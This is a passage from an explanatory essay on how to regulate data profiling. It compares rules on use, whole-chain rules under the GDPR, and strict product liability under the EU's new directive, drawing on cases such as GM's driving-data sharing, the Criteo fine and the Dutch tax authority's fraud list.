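| External review | Let the oversight authority examine its choice of data and methods |
| Sunset clause | Evaluate each large project after three to five years, and stop it if it has largely failed to achieve its goals |
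| Tighter rules on profiling | Keep errors within set margins, and never let a computer's answer end the discussion with a citizen |

The American advisers thought it pointless to regulate an analysis that nobody had yet put to use, but the Dutch council thought that people make the important choices during analysis, when they pick the data, the algorithm and the weight of each factor. The porter's case supports the Dutch view, because the mistake about the bus was in the analysis. An insurer that only buys scores may not know that it is breaking a rule about passengers.

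The sunset clause is the council's most original proposal, because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining. The legal basis for SyRI, the secret Dutch system for finding benefit fraud, dated from 2014, so a five-year limit would have forced the government to justify it before a court stopped it in 2020. But the council wrote its proposals for the police, intelligence services, tax officials and other public bodies. A parliament can make its own agencies report to it much more easily than it can make every data broker do so.

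Prabhu, who also favours rules on use, calls the task challenging. Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, was much more critical in a 2014 essay for *Slate*, "The Potemkinism of Privacy Pragmatism". He argued that a rule on use can work only if somebody sees the use, and that companies can hide what they do with data once they are free to collect them. Outsiders can often observe collection, as the researchers who recorded the traffic from iPhones did, but use takes place on a company's own computers.

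The Dutch tax authority shows how long a use of data can stay hidden, even in government. For more than six years it kept a list of people it had connected with possible fraud. The list grew to about 270,000 names, and many of these people did not know they were on it. The authority closed the list in 2020, and the Dutch privacy regulator fined it €3.7 million two years later. An external review like the one the WRR proposed might have caught the problem sooner if the tax authority had told the reviewers about the list.

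An American case is more mixed. In March 2024 the journalist Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* that General Motors had been passing details of its customers' driving to the data company LexisNexis, which used them to produce risk scores for insurers. Kenn Dahl, a driver whose premium had risen by 21%, asked LexisNexis for his file and received 258 pages, more than half of which listed journeys that he and his wife had made. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which is largely a law about use, gave him the right to see the file. This let him find out what had happened, but by then LexisNexis had months of his journeys on file, and a journalist told the public before any regulator did. The FTC's remedy, completed in January 2026, again restricts the flow of data, by barring General Motors from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

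Hoofnagle's objection is weaker when the use of data has an effect that the person is bound to notice. An insurer can't hide a higher premium from the customer who pays it, and a state could require the insurer to list every score it buys. The objection is strongest when people are left out of something without knowing it. A woman who never sees a job advertisement has no reason to ask who made that decision.

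Rules on use can also be challenged in the United States as limits on free speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law on those grounds. The law had restricted both the sale of pharmacy records for marketing and drug companies' use of them. Narrower laws may survive, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act has lasted for more than fifty years.

### Eight years of the GDPR

The European Union's GDPR covers every stage of data handling, from collection to use. By 2026, there had been eight years to see how well this works.

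France's case against Criteo shows the law working as its drafters hoped. Criteo is an advertising company that tracks people across its partners' websites, and those partners were supposed to get their visitors' consent. In June 2023 the French data protection authority fined Criteo €40 million, partly because it hadn't checked that the partners did so. A company in the middle of the chain was held responsible for its partners' consent screens, which gives it a reason to police them. But the fine came nearly five years after campaign groups complained about Criteo in 2018.

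The law firm DLA Piper counted about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines between May 2018 and January 2026. The largest was the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Ireland imposed more than half of the total because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. By early 2026, however, it had collected only about €20 million of the €4 billion it had imposed, since companies don't have to pay until the courts have dealt with their appeals.

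The campaign group noyb calculated from official figures that only about 1.3% of cases before European authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. noyb brings many complaints itself and has an interest in showing that regulators are too lenient. Some of the cases without a fine were trivial, and in others the company fixed the problem when the regulator wrote to it. Still, a company weighing the risk of breaking the law will take the low rate of fines into account.

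Companies outside Europe can be even harder to reach. Clearview AI, an American firm with no office in the EU, collected billions of photographs from the web to build a face recognition system. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined it about €90 million in total, but it has largely ignored the fines.

To test whether the GDPR changed what companies did, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 popular websites and counted the outside technology firms, such as advertising networks, that each one connected to. A week after the law took effect, the number had fallen by 15%, but by the end of 2018 it had returned to its original level. The most likely explanation is that website owners were nervous at first and relaxed when few penalties followed. Similarly, many apps in the iPhone study contacted trackers as soon as they opened,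 before anyone could have consented, although European law had required consent for years.

Some of this should improve. From April 2027, a new EU regulation will give authorities deadlines for cross-border cases, normally between 12 and 15 months. Court rulings that took years to obtain, such as the one on credit scores, now apply to every similar company. But authorities will still have to investigate firms largely one by one. The GDPR shows that a legislature can bind the whole chain, but it also supports Prabhu's milder claim that the chain will be hard for anyone to monitor.

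### Making someone pay

The fourth response, strict liability, requires much less monitoring because the injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was at fault. The EU has had such a rule for ordinary goods since 1985. Its new Product Liability Directive extends the rule to software, including AI systems, and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026.

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Normally the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be a hopeless task with an opaque algorithm. The directive makes it easier. Suppose an app that calculates insulin doses tells a diabetic to take far too much, and she ends up in hospital:

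1. She gives the court enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her medical records and the dose on her screen.
2. The court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which might include its logs and test results. It protects trade secrets, and can ask for the evidence in a form that people can understand.
3. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the app was defective.
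4. If the maker does comply but the app is so complex that she would still have excessive difficulty proving her case, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.
5. The maker can try to prove the opposite.

Neither the patient nor the judge has to understand the app. If nobody can explain why the app suggested that dose, the maker usually bears the cost, which gives it a reason to build software it can explain. As long as the maker controls the product, it also remains liable for defects that come from its updates or from what the software learns after the sale. As under the GDPR, the patient can claim the full amount from any one of several liable firms.

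Much will depend on what judges accept as "likely" and as an excessive difficulty, and there are no decisions yet. The bigger limitation is that the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of private data. It leaves out purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
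| --- | --- |
| A wrong insulin dose puts someone in hospital | Yes |
| A faulty update destroys a family's photographs | Yes |
| A bad driving score raises the porter's premium | No, the loss is purely financial |
| A broker sells the porter's location history | No, not as an invasion of privacy alone |
| New mothers don't see a job advertisement | No, this would be discrimination |

Most of the harms people fear from big data are in the last three rows. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to sue over other damage from AI, including discrimination, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

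Europeans can still claim compensation under the GDPR. In a 2023 case, the Austrian postal service had used an algorithm to guess which political parties people favoured. One man was offended by the party it had assigned to him and asked for €1,000. The EU's Court of Justice held that claimants must have suffered actual damage from a breach of the law, but that the damage doesn't have to be serious. Sums tend to be small. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court suggested that €100 might be appropriate for someone who had only lost control of data that strangers had copied from Facebook. Hardly anyone would go to court alone for that, but about six million people in Germany were affected. If all of them claimed €100, Facebook's owner would owe €600 million.

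### What each approach requires a regulator to see

The four approaches differ most in how much somebody has to find out before they work.

| Approach | What the regulator or court must see | What it need not see | Where it goes blind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control by gatekeepers | What a few large companies have built, and whether they follow similar rules themselves | The thousands of apps and websites behind them | Data that pass between companies' servers |
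| Rules on use | The decision and the data or score behind it | How each firm got the data | Uses that the person never notices |
| Rules for the whole chain | Every firm and what it does with the data | Very little | Firms that are unknown, abroad or too numerous |
| Strict liability | The injury and a likely connection to the product | How the product works inside | Harms that the law leaves out or the victim never discovers |

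Rules that cover more also require enforcers to see more. The GDPR covers nearly everything and requires the most investigation. Product liability requires the least investigation, because the victim brings the case and the maker has to produce the records, but it doesn't cover most harms from data. Regulating gatekeepers means the regulator has few companies to inspect, although it then has to worry about their power.

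A rule on use would probably be the easiest to enforce in the porter's case. A state insurance department knows which insurers it supervises. If each had to name the scores behind its prices, the department would learn about the analytics firm without tracing any location readings, and could ask the firm to test how its score treats bus passengers. That works because car insurance has a supervisor and the porter sees the premium. If an employer had bought the same score and quietly dropped the porter from a list of candidates for a driving job, perhaps nothing would have prompted anyone to investigate.
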